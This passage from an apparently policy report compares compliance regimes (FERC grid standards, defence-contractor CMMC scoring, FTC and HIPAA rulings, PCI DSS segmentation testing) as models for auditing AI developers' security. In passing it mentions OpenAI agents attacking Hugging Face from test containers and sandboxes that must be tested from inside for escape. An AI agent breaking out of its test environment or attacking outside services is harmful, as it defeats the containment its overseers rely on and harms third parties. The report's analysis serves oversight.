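The numeric categories remain, but FERC is still adjusting the wording around them. In March, FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 revised standards, four new definitions and 18 revised definitions. The new terms include "Virtual Cyber Asset" and "Shared Cyber Infrastructure". NERC proposed replacing "technical feasibility" with "per system capability" in nine requirements and adding the new phrase to six more, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). Auditors will presumably have to judge what each system can do.

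FERC's *Supply Chain Risk Management Reliability Standards Revisions* (2025) gave NERC 18 months to close gaps in the rules on suppliers, so another revision is due by March 2027. The scope of the rules has also been unclear again. In 2025, FERC approved a standard for monitoring traffic inside utilities' networks and told NERC to extend it. RTO Insider's *FERC Responds to ERO's INSM Clarification Filing* reports that FERC then had to further explain the term "CIP-networked environment", which determines which parts of a network utilities must monitor.

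## Defence contractors: from "adequate security" to outside assessment

Under the first grid rules, utilities could decide that most of the requirements did not apply to them. American defence contractors had less say over the requirements, but for years usually only the contractors themselves judged whether they had met them. The Defense Department planned to start requiring outside assessments widely on 10 November 2026 but suspended that plan in July, so most contractors still assess their own compliance.

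### A vague phrase with a list attached

Contractors keep military drawings, test data and manuals on their own computers. Much of this material is sensitive but not secret, and the government calls it controlled unclassified information. Contracts that involve it include a clause requiring "adequate security". The phrase was already in the clause's November 2013 version, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *252.204–7012 Safeguarding of unclassified controlled technical information* (2014). The current version, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), defines it as protective measures "commensurate with the consequences and probability of loss", misuse or unauthorised access.

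With only that definition, two assessors could disagree about how likely a theft was and how much it would matter. But the clause also sets a minimum. Contractors had to implement the requirements in NIST's Special Publication (SP) 800-171 "as soon as practical", and by 31 December 2017 at the latest. There are 110 of them, which CyberSheath, a compliance firm, sorts into 14 families, from two requirements on personnel to 22 on access control. (SP 800-53, a larger NIST catalogue, is the base of a security standard for AI.)

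The clause leaves some flexibility. A contractor must add further measures where it "reasonably determines" that they may be needed. A contractor that thinks a requirement doesn't apply, or that has an equally effective alternative, can ask the department's chief information officer to agree in writing. Anthropic, by contrast, decides for itself whether a substitute measure is good enough.

The clause's scope is less certain. It covers information that the department has marked, as well as information in a protected category that the contractor creates or collects for the contract. The contractor has to identify the second kind itself. Secureframe, a compliance software company, reports in its news tracker *Where CMMC stands right now* (2026) that several industry groups complained of unclear or inconsistent marking when the department asked for comments on its rules in 2026. A firm that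 can't tell which of its drawings are covered has to protect its whole network or risk leaving covered information unprotected.

### From 110 down to minus 203

At first, a contractor's bid counted as a promise to meet the requirements. The contractor also had to write a system security plan and a plan of action for anything unfinished. The security plan describes the boundaries of the contractor's systems, their connections to other systems and how the contractor meets each requirement. The Department of Defense (2020) then introduced a standard score. Since November 2020, contractors covered by the clause have needed a score no more than three years old in a department database, according to training slides from DARPA (2026), the department's research agency.

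The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) starts every contractor at 110 and deducts points for each unmet requirement. A gap costs five points if it could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of the data, three if its effect is confined, and one if its effect is limited or indirect. Adding up the deductions explains the odd-looking minimum:

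| Deduction if unmet | Number of requirements | Largest total deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 42 | 210 |
| 3 points | 14 | 42 |
| 1 point | 51 | 51 |
| 3 or 5 points, depending on what is in place | 2 | 10 |
| None, but no score is possible without it (the security plan) | 1 | – |
| **Total** | **110** | **313** |

A contractor that has a security plan and nothing else therefore scores 110 − 313 = −203.

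Except for the two requirements with a split deduction, a partly implemented requirement earns no credit, even if the contractor has a plan to complete it. This leaves much less room for argument, but two provisions are more lenient. A "temporary deficiency" counts as implemented if a plan of action properly addresses it, and "temporary" has no fixed limit beyond what is reasonable. Lasting exceptions for unusual equipment also count as implemented if the security plan describes them. A contractor assessing itself only has to write these exceptions down, whereas FERC made utilities submit comparable ones for approval.

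The department has three levels of assessment. In a Basic assessment, the contractor scores itself. In a Medium assessment, government staff read the security plan and check whether its descriptions properly address the requirements. In a High assessment, they also check that the contractor has done what the plan describes. The department's methodology rates confidence in a Basic score as "Low" because the contractor produced it.

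### How to assess one requirement

Under requirement 3.13.6, contractors must deny network traffic by default and allow it only by exception, which amounts to an allowlist. A contractor that fails this requirement loses five points. According to *CMMC Requirement SC.L2-3.13.6*, guidance from the defence industry group ND-ISAC, the requirement applies to inbound and outbound traffic, both at the edge of a system and at identified points inside it.

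The companion guide, SP 800-171A, is NIST's *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (2018). It divides the requirement into two questions: whether the system denies traffic by default, and whether it allows traffic by exception. A copy of the procedure on Hugging Face lists three ways to find out:

| Method | What or whom | What it might reveal (invented examples) |
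|---|---|---|
| Examine | Policies, the security plan, design documents, configuration settings, logs | An old firewall rule that lets everything through |
| Interview | Network administrators, system developers, staff responsible for security and for the boundary | A second connection that is missing from the diagram |
| Test | The mechanisms that manage traffic where the system connects to others | A firewall that ignores its own settings |

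Secureframe counts 320 such questions across the 110 requirements. Each is far easier to check than the claim that "the environment is secure". However, the guide describes the methods and the items to examine as "potential", so two assessors may still gather different evidence.

A system can also pass this check without being isolated in the way AI testing requires. Assessment guidance reproduced in Truyo's *SC.L2-3.13.6* gives an example of how to "properly isolate" a network that holds sensitive data. An engineer sets the firewall to deny everything, finds that the services inside need outbound web traffic, allows it, and records the reason for each rule. Unless another rule limits the destinations, a program on that network can contact any web server. The engineer must justify each exception, but the requirement doesn't limit how broad an exception can be. OpenAI's test containers might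 well have passed, with the online package server as a documented exception.

### MORSECORP's two scores

The government can demand access for a Medium or High assessment, but otherwise nobody outside the company has to check that its score matches the security of its computers. For example, MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor for the Army and Air Force, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a cybersecurity consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. The company admitted both figures when it settled, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

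A score of 104 means a loss of six points, for example from one serious gap and one minor one, while −142 means a loss of 252 out of a possible 313. Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program*, a law firm's summary, adds that the company had implemented only 22% of the controls by then. This is consistent with the score, since the company had failed 78% of the requirements and lost 80% of the points.

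The scores are eighteen months apart, and the admitted facts don't include how MORSECORP arrived at 104 or what a consultant would have found at the time. But the company had no consolidated security plan for its systems from January 2018 until the month it submitted that score, and the methodology doesn't allow a score without one. It had also used an outside email host since 2018 without making sure the host met the government's security baseline for cloud services.

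The 246-point gap probably arose mainly because nobody independent had checked, not because the requirements were too vague to score. Generous readings, such as giving credit for half-finished work, could explain some of it, but two competent assessors are unlikely to disagree about whether a written plan exists.

MORSECORP left its score of 104 in the department's database for almost a year after the consultant's warning. It corrected the score in June 2023, three months after receiving a government subpoena. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the resulting settlement as the first based on a contractor's failure to promptly update its own score after an outside assessment came out lower.

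The government brought the case under the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government payment. Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. The whistleblower in this case was MORSECORP's head of security, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. The whistleblower's share was $851,000.

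It was the ninth settlement since the Justice Department began a campaign against cybersecurity fraud in 2021, and the third to focus on SP 800-171, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). Secureframe reports two more from November 2026. ILC Dover and a related company agreed to pay $13 million over alleged failures between January 2018 and October 2024. Johnson Controls and two subsidiaries agreed to pay $5 million over alleged failures during a period that ended in August 2025. Former employees, including ILC's former director of cybersecurity, brought both cases.

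These cases can't show how many contractors inflate their scores, because most come to light when an insider sues. If the allegations are right, though, companies can miss written requirements for about seven years despite the threat of heavy penalties. The Act also requires a claim for government money, so an AI developer that breaks a promise in its own framework would not normally be liable under it unless a government contract contained the same promise.

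### Adding an outside assessor

The Defense Department established the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to provide the missing check. For most sensitive data, it uses the same 110 requirements but changes who decides whether a contractor meets them. GovWhitePapers, a site for government suppliers, outlines CMMC's first two levels, and Morrison Foerster's *Department of War Suspends CMMC* (2026) describes who was to certify contractors at the upper two.

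| Level | Requirements | Assessor under the original plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic controls | The contractor |
| 2 | All 110 in SP 800-171 | An accredited outside company, or the contractor itself for some contracts |
| 3 | The 110 and some stricter ones | A Defense Department assessment team |

Self-assessment at Level 2 was supposed to become rare. *CMMC 48 CFR Clears Regulatory Review*, published by ISI, a company that sells compliance services, said that fewer than 5% of contractors that handle controlled information would self-assess at that level. A certificate would last three years, and the contractor would have to reaffirm its compliance each year.

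The department planned four phases. Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. Phase 2 would have made outside certification a normal condition of Level 2 contracts from 10 November 2026, but it never started. On 13 July 2026, the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced its immediate suspension. (The Defense Department now uses the name Department of War.)

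In September, the department told its contracting officers to accept self-assessments and to remove outside assessments from existing contracts when they next renewed or modified them. Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) points out that this order will be harder to reverse than the original suspension would have been, because it changes the contract rules. A task force had 60 days, until 11 September, to review the programme, but the department still had not released the report by mid-November. An internal summary, described in Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), lists several possible steps. According to Secureframe, one is to restart Phase 2 within about 90 days for a smaller group of contractors.

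The 110 requirements still apply, and the government still carries out some assessments, but self-assessment is again the main check. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* notes that this may increase contractors' exposure to the False Claims Act, since so much now depends on their own statements.

### Cost, assessors and out-of-date certificates

Cost was the main reason for the suspension. Outside certification could cost a small firm up to about $593,800, according to a Small Business Administration estimate cited by Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (Stone, 2026) reports that industry executives had warned that the rule was driving small suppliers out of military work. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, later said that more than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to its request for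 comments supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That support is not surprising, because many of the respondents would have had to pay for certification.

Defenders of CMMC reply that it only formalises standards contractors should already have been following. That is a good answer to complaints about the cost of controls that were due by the end of 2017. It doesn't address the assessor's fee or the extra paperwork, which are a greater burden for a machine shop with twenty employees than for a large manufacturer. A Senate bill would offer grants of up to $100,000 towards Level 2 assessments, but it stalled in July.

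The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has a stake in the outcome, calls CMMC's market-based approach "the converse of bureaucracy". It supports cutting duplicate documents and "inconsistent conformity interpretations". It thereby concedes that assessors have not always reached the same verdict, even with 110 requirements and a detailed guide. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that universities want more flexible requirements. That might well make compliance easier, but it would also give assessors more room to disagree.

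*Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a shortage of assessors was another reason for the pause. ISI calculated that only 0.35% of the defence industry held a certificate in August 2025. That was before contracts began to include CMMC requirements, so the figure may reflect low demand as much as a lack of assessors. Restarting with fewer contractors would ease the shortage. Cost and the supply of assessors should be less serious obstacles to auditing frontier AI developers, which are few and have far more money than small defence suppliers.

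A certificate describes a contractor's security only at the time of the assessment, and the contractor could open its firewall the next day. This objection applies more strongly to AI companies, which may rebuild their test environments much more often than a factory changes its network. Davies wants security checks to be "contiguous and continuous". Software could probably monitor firewall rules this way, but it would be less useful for judging whether staff know what to do in an emergency.

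But replacing outside assessments with self-assessments doesn't solve this problem, because a self-assessment also describes one moment and can stay on file for three years. MORSECORP's score of 104 was still recent enough to count when the company finally corrected it. Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, argues in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard.

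Early evidence on the effects of the pause comes mostly from companies that sell compliance services. In a survey by one of them, Redspin, 78.2% of contractors were still working towards certification or already had a Level 2 certificate. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) covers two other surveys and reports that contractors have become more confident about their compliance while their ability to prove it has lagged. In September, assessors asked how, without outside certification, the department would know that contractors were following the rules. Davies replied that it was "still something that we need to resolve".

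## "Reasonable" security in health and consumer law: what courts would enforce

For defence contractors, "adequate security" means meeting a list of 110 requirements. Many other American organisations that hold personal data have instead had a duty to protect it "reasonably". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces duties of this kind to protect consumers, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) does so for patient records. Each lost an appeal because of how it had worded its requirements. The FTC's order was too vague for a judge to tell whether a company had obeyed it. HHS's rule was clear enough, but it required much less than the department had assumed.

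### LabMD and the "reasonably designed" programme

The FTC lost in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), a ruling by the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a small laboratory that tested samples for cancer. In 2005, against company policy, somebody installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on the billing manager's computer. The billing manager had marked a whole folder of documents for sharing, so any of the network's millions of users could download them. One was a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of 9,300 people.

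Tiversa, a data security company, downloaded the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services by falsely claiming that the file was spreading. LabMD refused, and the following year Tiversa arranged for the FTC to get the file.

The FTC can act against "unfair" business practices. Its complaint against LabMD went beyond LimeWire and alleged seven broad failings, including poor staff training and out-of-date operating systems, which "taken together" amounted to unreasonable security. An administrative judge dismissed the case because the FTC had not shown that substantial injury to consumers had happened or was likely. The commissioners overruled the judge in 2016. They ordered LabMD to run a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, with safeguards "appropriate to" its size, its activities and the sensitivity of the data. The order would last at least 20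 years.

The appeal court refused to enforce it. To explain why, the judges imagined what would happen if the FTC accused LabMD of disobeying:

1. The FTC claims that LabMD's programme lacks some measure, "x", and so is not reasonably designed.
2. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need x. An equally qualified expert for the FTC disagrees.
3. The order doesn't mention x or give the judge any way to choose between the experts.
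4. The FTC has to prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, so it must lose.

If the judge ordered LabMD to adopt x anyway, the FTC could come back for y and then z, and the judge would end up managing the company's security. LabMD could be fined up to $41,484 for each violation or each day of a continuing one, so a violation that lasted a year could bring about $15 million in penalties. The court held that punishing someone under an order too vague to follow may deny them due process.

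The order was therefore not checkable, but the court suggested that a complaint limited to LimeWire could have led to an "easily enforceable" order to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs. An assessor could check compliance by trying to install one. But that order would not have addressed the untrained staff or the old operating systems, which might well have caused the next leak. The FTC had good reason to want a broad order, even though it couldn't enforce the one it wrote.

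The court reviewed only the FTC's order, and assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice, as the law firm Dechert noted. Alston & Bird's *LabMD* (2018) warned against concluding that the FTC could no longer regulate data security. The ruling binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so most national companies could bring their challenge there.

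### M.D. Anderson and "a mechanism"

HHS's case concerned a Texas cancer hospital that lost three unencrypted devices holding data on more than 34,000 patients. A thief took a faculty member's laptop in 2012, a trainee lost a USB drive the same year, and a visiting researcher lost another USB drive in 2013. HHS fined the hospital $4,348,000, and the hospital appealed.

The fine was based on rules made under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). One of them, part of HIPAA's Security Rule for electronic patient data, required organisations to "implement a mechanism to encrypt and decrypt" such data. The hospital had a policy requiring staff to encrypt confidential data on portable devices. It gave them a tool for doing so, trained them to use it, and had a separate system for encrypting email. HHS argued that the three devices showed these measures were not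 enough.

The Fifth Circuit rejected that argument in *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* (2021). The judges noted that the rule did not specify how effective a mechanism had to be or how strictly an organisation had to enforce it. They imagined an organisation that pays for military-grade encryption on a million USB drives, but three leave the factory unencrypted and are stolen. That organisation would have broken the rule as HHS read it. The court concluded that the hospital had "a mechanism", even if it should have had a better one, and that HHS was free to propose a stricter rule.

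Unlike "reasonably designed", "a mechanism" is easy to check. Two assessors who saw the hospital's policy, encryption tool and training would probably agree that it had one. The rule failed because so little was enough to satisfy it, just as a four-digit code could count as "protecting" a model's weights in the first section's example.

HHS had also fined the hospital for "disclosing" the data. Its regulation defined disclosure as the "release, transfer, provision of access to, or divulging" of information outside the organisation, and an HHS judge had treated any loss of control as a release. The court disagreed, saying that these verbs describe actions the organisation takes and that someone outside it has to receive the information. HHS couldn't prove that anyone had. AI companies that promise to prevent "unauthorised release" of model weights could face the same dispute over whether theft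 counts.

The court gave two other reasons for cancelling the fine, and either would have been enough. HHS had imposed no penalty on another hospital, Cedars-Sinai, after a burglar took an unencrypted laptop with data on more than 33,000 patients, and it had not justified the difference. HHS had also applied an annual limit of $1.5 million for each rule, when the law set $100,000. It admitted during the appeal that it could not defend more than $450,000, so most of the fine would have been cancelled however the court interpreted "a mechanism".

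According to a summary on JD Supra, this was the first time an organisation had taken a HIPAA fine to a federal appeal court, and the ruling does not bind courts outside the Fifth Circuit (Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas). *Why this case doesn't mean game over for HIPAA data security enforcement*, published by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, argued that HHS could still enforce its rules. HHS reached seven settlements over possible Security Rule violations in 2023, but settlements do not test the rule's wording in court.

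### How "addressable" came to mean optional

The Security Rule divides its detailed safeguards into "required" and "addressable" ones, and encryption is addressable. Covington's *HHS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Update the HIPAA Security Rule* (2025) explains that an organisation must assess whether an addressable safeguard is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances. If so, it must adopt the safeguard. If not, it must document why and adopt an equivalent measure that is reasonable and appropriate. M.D. Anderson had decided that encryption was appropriate, so the court didn't have to consider the "addressable" label.

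*HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), HHS's proposal to revise the rule, would change the system because HHS was concerned that some organisations treated addressable safeguards as optional, and even acted as if they could ignore the broader standard that the safeguards served. HHS called this reading incorrect.

The reading is understandable, though, because an organisation can end up with neither the safeguard nor a substitute if neither is "reasonable and appropriate". HHS's own advisory committee recommended removing the option to adopt neither, which implies that the option existed. An organisation that skipped the assessment was clearly breaking the rule, but one that did the assessment and then adopted neither might not have been. A commenter warned HHS in 2013 that the label was ambiguous, but HHS kept it for flexibility.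 HHS now considers that extra flexibility inadequate to ensure that organisations protect their data.

In a 2021 survey that HHS cites, only half of health care security professionals reported that their organisations encrypted data in transit everywhere. It is unclear how many of the rest had documented a reason for not doing so. The label can't fully explain the low rate, because compliance with some required safeguards was just as poor. HHS audited 207 organisations in 2016 and 2017 and found that only 14% of health providers and insurers, and 17% of their contractors, were substantially meeting their duty to analyse risks. Making every safeguard required may therefore achieve less than HHS hopes unless HHS also checks compliance more often.

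### The FTC's named controls

The FTC made its standard order more specific in 2019, partly because of the LabMD ruling, the head of its consumer protection bureau wrote in January 2020. The new orders still began with a general duty to run a security programme, but added particular measures such as yearly staff training, access controls, encryption and a system for installing security updates. Outside assessors had to identify the evidence for their conclusions and could not rely mainly on what managers told them. A senior manager also had to certify compliance every year. Companies usually accept these orders as part of a settlement, so appeal courts have had little chance to rule on the new wording.

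The FTC could also write general rules for financial businesses other than banks, such as mortgage brokers and car dealers that arrange loans. Its 2002 Safeguards Rule required a security programme "appropriate to" a firm's size, its activities and the sensitivity of its data. The FTC's order against LabMD used almost the same words. In 2021 the FTC kept that general duty but added specific controls, most of which took effect in June 2023. Two commissioners dissented, partly because they thought the new rule too prescriptive.

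HHS proposed a similar change to the health rule in January 2025. The table compares some of the main requirements.

| | HIPAA rule in force | HHS proposal | FTC Safeguards Rule since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | "A mechanism", subject to the addressable process | Data in storage and in transit, with limited exceptions | Data in storage and on outside networks, unless this is infeasible and the firm's security head approves an alternative |
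| Login | Verify that users are who they claim to be | More than one proof of identity, with limited exceptions | The same, unless the security head approves an equivalent in writing |
| Testing | "Periodic" evaluation | Vulnerability scans every six months and a penetration test every year | The same intervals, unless the firm monitors its systems continuously |

The exceptions the FTC allows are easy to find because someone has to approve them, but that person works for the firm or for a provider it has hired. Power companies and defence contractors need an outside authority to approve some of theirs. An FTC investigator can confirm that an exception was approved and still disagree with the decision.

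### The health proposal in late 2026

HHS would abolish the addressable category and make nearly every safeguard compulsory. Among other deadlines, organisations would have to update their equipment inventory and network map every year and have written procedures to restore important systems within 72 hours. Responding to the M.D. Anderson ruling, HHS argued that written policies alone can't protect data and that organisations should have encryption in place throughout their systems. According to IAPP's *HHS proposes major overhaul of HIPAA Security Rule*, organisations would have to use encryption but could choose which product.

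The proposal is not law, and the old rule still applies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS has moved the target date for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified it as a long-term action. The law firm suspects that HHS will adopt only the less controversial parts. (HHS issued a separate HIPAA rule in late 2026, but GAO's *HIPAA Privacy Rule* shows that it concerns privacy and the coordination of care.)

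HHS received nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026) describes opposition from a coalition of more than 100 health care organisations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HIPAA Security Rule Proposed Changes in 2025* (2025) suggests that HHS might be going too far by requiring encryption in almost all cases.

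Makers of health record software have the opposite complaint, that some provisions are too vague. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) objects that encryption would have to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords would have to follow "current authoritative source recommendations", without HHS naming any standard or source. The association accepts that HHS wants rules that won't go out of date, but points out that the department already cites particular NIST publications in its guidance on data breaches. Without a named standard, an organisation could encrypt all its data and still have to argue with HHS about which standard applies.

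### Where "reasonable" still works

Supporters of a "reasonable" standard argue that it can cover a village doctor and a national insurer without a separate rule for each, and that it can change as threats do. The FTC's complaint against LabMD, for example, faulted the company for not requiring people to change their passwords periodically. NIST has advised against scheduled password changes since 2017. A detailed 20-year order based on the complaint could have forced LabMD to continue them anyway, while a duty to be reasonable would have let it stop.

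The argument about size is less persuasive, because a precise rule can also make allowances for small firms. The FTC exempts firms with data on fewer than 5,000 consumers from several duties, including written risk assessments and regular penetration tests, but not from encryption.

Courts also have long experience of judging reasonableness in negligence cases. Under a formula the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, failing to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the harm. Suppose encrypting a hospital's laptops costs $50,000 a year, and without encryption there is a 10% chance each year of a leak that does $2 million of harm. The expected harm is $200,000 a year, so the hospital should encrypt them. If the chance were 1%, the expected harm would be $20,000 a year, and leaving the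 laptops unencrypted might be reasonable.

A company also cannot necessarily defend itself by showing that its competitors are no better. In a 1932 case about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm, Hand's court held the tugs' owner responsible because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply radios. That is stricter than Google DeepMind's framework, under which matching other developers can be enough. Courts have also applied negligence law to personal data. In 2018, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let employees of the hospital group UPMC sue over stolen records, holding that an employer that collects such data must take reasonable care to protect it.

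LabMD is consistent with this use of the word, because the Eleventh Circuit thought the FTC had taken its standard from negligence law. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury knows what went wrong and only has to decide which expert is more likely to be right. In the hearing the court imagined, the FTC would have needed much stronger proof, and the company could have faced penalties for misjudging in advance what a court would consider reasonable. "Reasonable" therefore works better for deciding who should pay for an accident than for telling a company what to do next.

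M.D. Anderson weakens the defence in a different way, because the Fifth Circuit held HHS to the text of its rule. Regulators therefore cannot count on writing a general rule now and explaining later how much protection it requires. An agency that wants flexible wording still has to include some measure of effectiveness in the rule, such as encryption on every portable device that leaves the building.

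Negligence law would also be difficult to apply to frontier AI. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that someone will steal a model's weights or of the harm that would follow, so a jury would have little to put into Hand's formula. Plaintiffs must also have suffered harm before they can sue. Hugging Face might have a case over the attack by OpenAI's agents, but nobody could sue for negligence over a test environment that leaks without hurting anyone.

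## Payment card rules: testing whether a network is really separated

Under payment card industry rules, a company that says one part of its network is cut off from the rest must have someone try to break through at least once a year, even if no harm has occurred. Of the older regimes, this one comes closest to making "isolated" testable.

The rules are in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS. They apply to shops, banks, payment processors and anyone else who handles card data. PCI DSS is a private standard that the Council writes but does not enforce, as the Council's *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* points out. The card companies and the banks that process merchants' payments enforce it and decide who has to prove compliance. A merchant that doesn't comply risks losing the ability to take cards.

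### What counts as separate

The standard is built around the "cardholder data environment", which is the people, processes and systems that store, process or transmit card data, plus any system with an unrestricted connection to them. The standard also covers anything else that could affect the security of the data, such as the server that checks staff passwords.

Merchants don't have to separate this environment from the rest of their network, but they have a strong incentive to, because it makes their assessment cheaper. Suppose a retailer has 5,000 computers that can all reach each other, and 200 of them handle card data. The standard covers all 5,000. If the retailer puts those 200 and 50 supporting servers behind a firewall, the standard covers only those 250, and the assessor has a twentieth as much to examine. Separation, which the standard calls segmentation, can also make theft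 harder. But the retailer gets the cheaper assessment once the assessor accepts that the network is separated, even if the firewall lets through traffic it should block. Power companies had a similar incentive when they chose which of their assets were critical.

Optimistic claims about which systems are out of scope have contributed to breaches. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017) describes a common pattern in which attackers enter through systems that the company had ruled out of scope, then move from there towards the card data. Investigators also kept finding companies that did not know they had card data on the systems attackers broke into, according to the Council's *Guidance Clarifies Scoping Principles Outlined in the PCI Data Security Standard* (2016).

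Under the standard, a system is out of scope only if it could not affect the security of card data "even if that component was compromised". So even if an office computer has no login for the card systems, the assessor has to ask what an intruder with full control of it could do. The Council also recommends assuming that everything is in scope until someone has verified otherwise, which is the "rule out" approach that Assante urged the power industry to take.

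The office network and the card systems may share a server that distributes software updates. The PCI Security Standards Council puts such a server in scope and says it must not give out-of-scope machines a path to the card data. The office computers can use the server and stay out of scope only if the company has verified that they can't reach the card systems through it. A similar rule would have put OpenAI's package server in scope.

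### Testing the separation by attack

The definition doesn't settle whether a particular firewall is good enough. The PCI Security Standards Council says the answer is "highly variable" and depends on how a company has set up its network. So the standard requires penetration tests of the separation.

| Company | How often it must test |
|---|---|
| Merchants and most others | At least every 12 months, and after any change to the separation |
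| Service providers, which handle card data for other companies | At least every six months, and after any change |
| Providers that host several customers on shared systems | As for service providers, plus a test of the separation between customers every six months |

Service providers had to test the separation only once a year until February 2018, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How does PCI DSS Requirement 11.3.4.1 impact timing of penetration tests*. The Council requires them to test more often because their networks tend to be larger and change more often, which makes the separation more likely to fail.

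Each test has to cover every method of separation in use and confirm that these methods isolate the card environment from all out-of-scope systems. The tester can be an employee or an outsider, but must be qualified and organisationally independent. They don't need the Council's accreditation. If the tester finds an exploitable hole, the company must deal with it according to its risk and have the test repeated to verify the repair. The assessor reads the testing plan and the latest results, and interviews staff to confirm that the tester was qualified and independent, but doesn't repeat the test.

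This lets assessors answer much of the question "is it isolated?" from records. Two assessors with the test report and the log of firewall changes should agree on whether the test covered every method, and whether anyone changed the firewall afterwards without testing it again. They could still disagree about whether the tester tried hard enough, because the standard lets the depth of a test vary with the circumstances. The Council suggests scanning for machines and open ports that an outsider can reach, which would show whether an office computer can connect directly to a card system. A good tester would also check whether an intruder could get there by first taking over the shared update server, which the scan would not show.

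A clean result is also hard to interpret. The Council warns in its notes on penetration testing that a test which finds nothing usually points to a weak tester rather than a secure network. But a company claiming that its card systems are separate needs the test to find nothing. Anyone relying on that result should want to know how long the tester spent, what access they had, and which routes they tried.

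Another rule in the standard requires companies to search for unauthorised wireless access points even if they have banned wireless. A similar rule could have helped Anthropic and Irregular in 2026, when neither checked whether their supposedly offline test machines were disconnected. The card tests mostly check whether intruders can get in, but testers of an AI sandbox have to start inside and try to get out.

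### Target's certificate

In September 2013, Target, one of the largest American retailers, received a certificate of compliance with PCI DSS. Its chief financial officer, Mulligan (2014), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation*, told Congress that this meant meeting about 300 separate requirements. Two months later, criminals were copying card numbers from its cash registers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) pieced together what happened:

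1. Attackers sent infected emails to Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania, and stole its login for Target's network. Fazio used this login for billing, contracts and project management.
2. They entered Target's network on 12 November.
3. They got from the outer part of the network to the registers. Target was still investigating how when Mulligan testified in March 2014.
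4. By 30 November they had infected most of the registers with software that copied card data from memory before encryption.
5. From 2 December they sent the data to servers outside the company.
6. The Justice Department alerted Target on 12 December, and Target confirmed the breach three days later.

The thieves took about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million people. Target later reported costs of $248 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*.

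Target was more exact in its annual report, where it said the assessor had found "the portion of our network that handles payment card information" compliant. The certificate did not cover the rest of the network, which probably included the supplier billing system. PCI DSS required a second proof of identity for remote access to the payment network, but a former manager said that Target rarely asked low-level contractors for one. That would have mattered much less if nobody could get from the billing system to the registers. The certificate's value therefore depended on whether the payment network was really separated from the rest.

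The Senate Commerce Committee staff inferred from the attackers' route that Target had failed to properly isolate its most sensitive systems. They wrote only that this "appears" to be so because they were relying on press reports and outside analyses. Even if they were right, the certificate has several possible explanations. The assessor may have missed a flaw in September, or someone may have opened a path in the following weeks. The separation may also have met the 2010 version of the standard, which applied at the time, and the attackers got past it anyway. The public evidence doesn't show which of these happened, but in each case the certificate failed to establish that an intruder in the supplier system could not reach the registers in November.

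Target had another problem besides separation. Its security software reportedly raised urgent alerts when the attackers installed the program that sent the data out, and staff did not act on them. OpenAI's staff made a comparable mistake in June 2026. After the Target breach, Mulligan listed more segmentation first among the company's technical repairs.

### How many companies stay compliant

PCI DSS requires companies to keep all their controls in place all year, but the formal assessment is annual. Verizon, which sells security assessments, has tried to measure compliance during the year by counting how many companies meet every requirement at an interim assessment, some months before the annual one.

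| Year | Companies meeting every requirement |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 11.1% |
| 2013 | 20.0% |
| 2014 | 37.1% |
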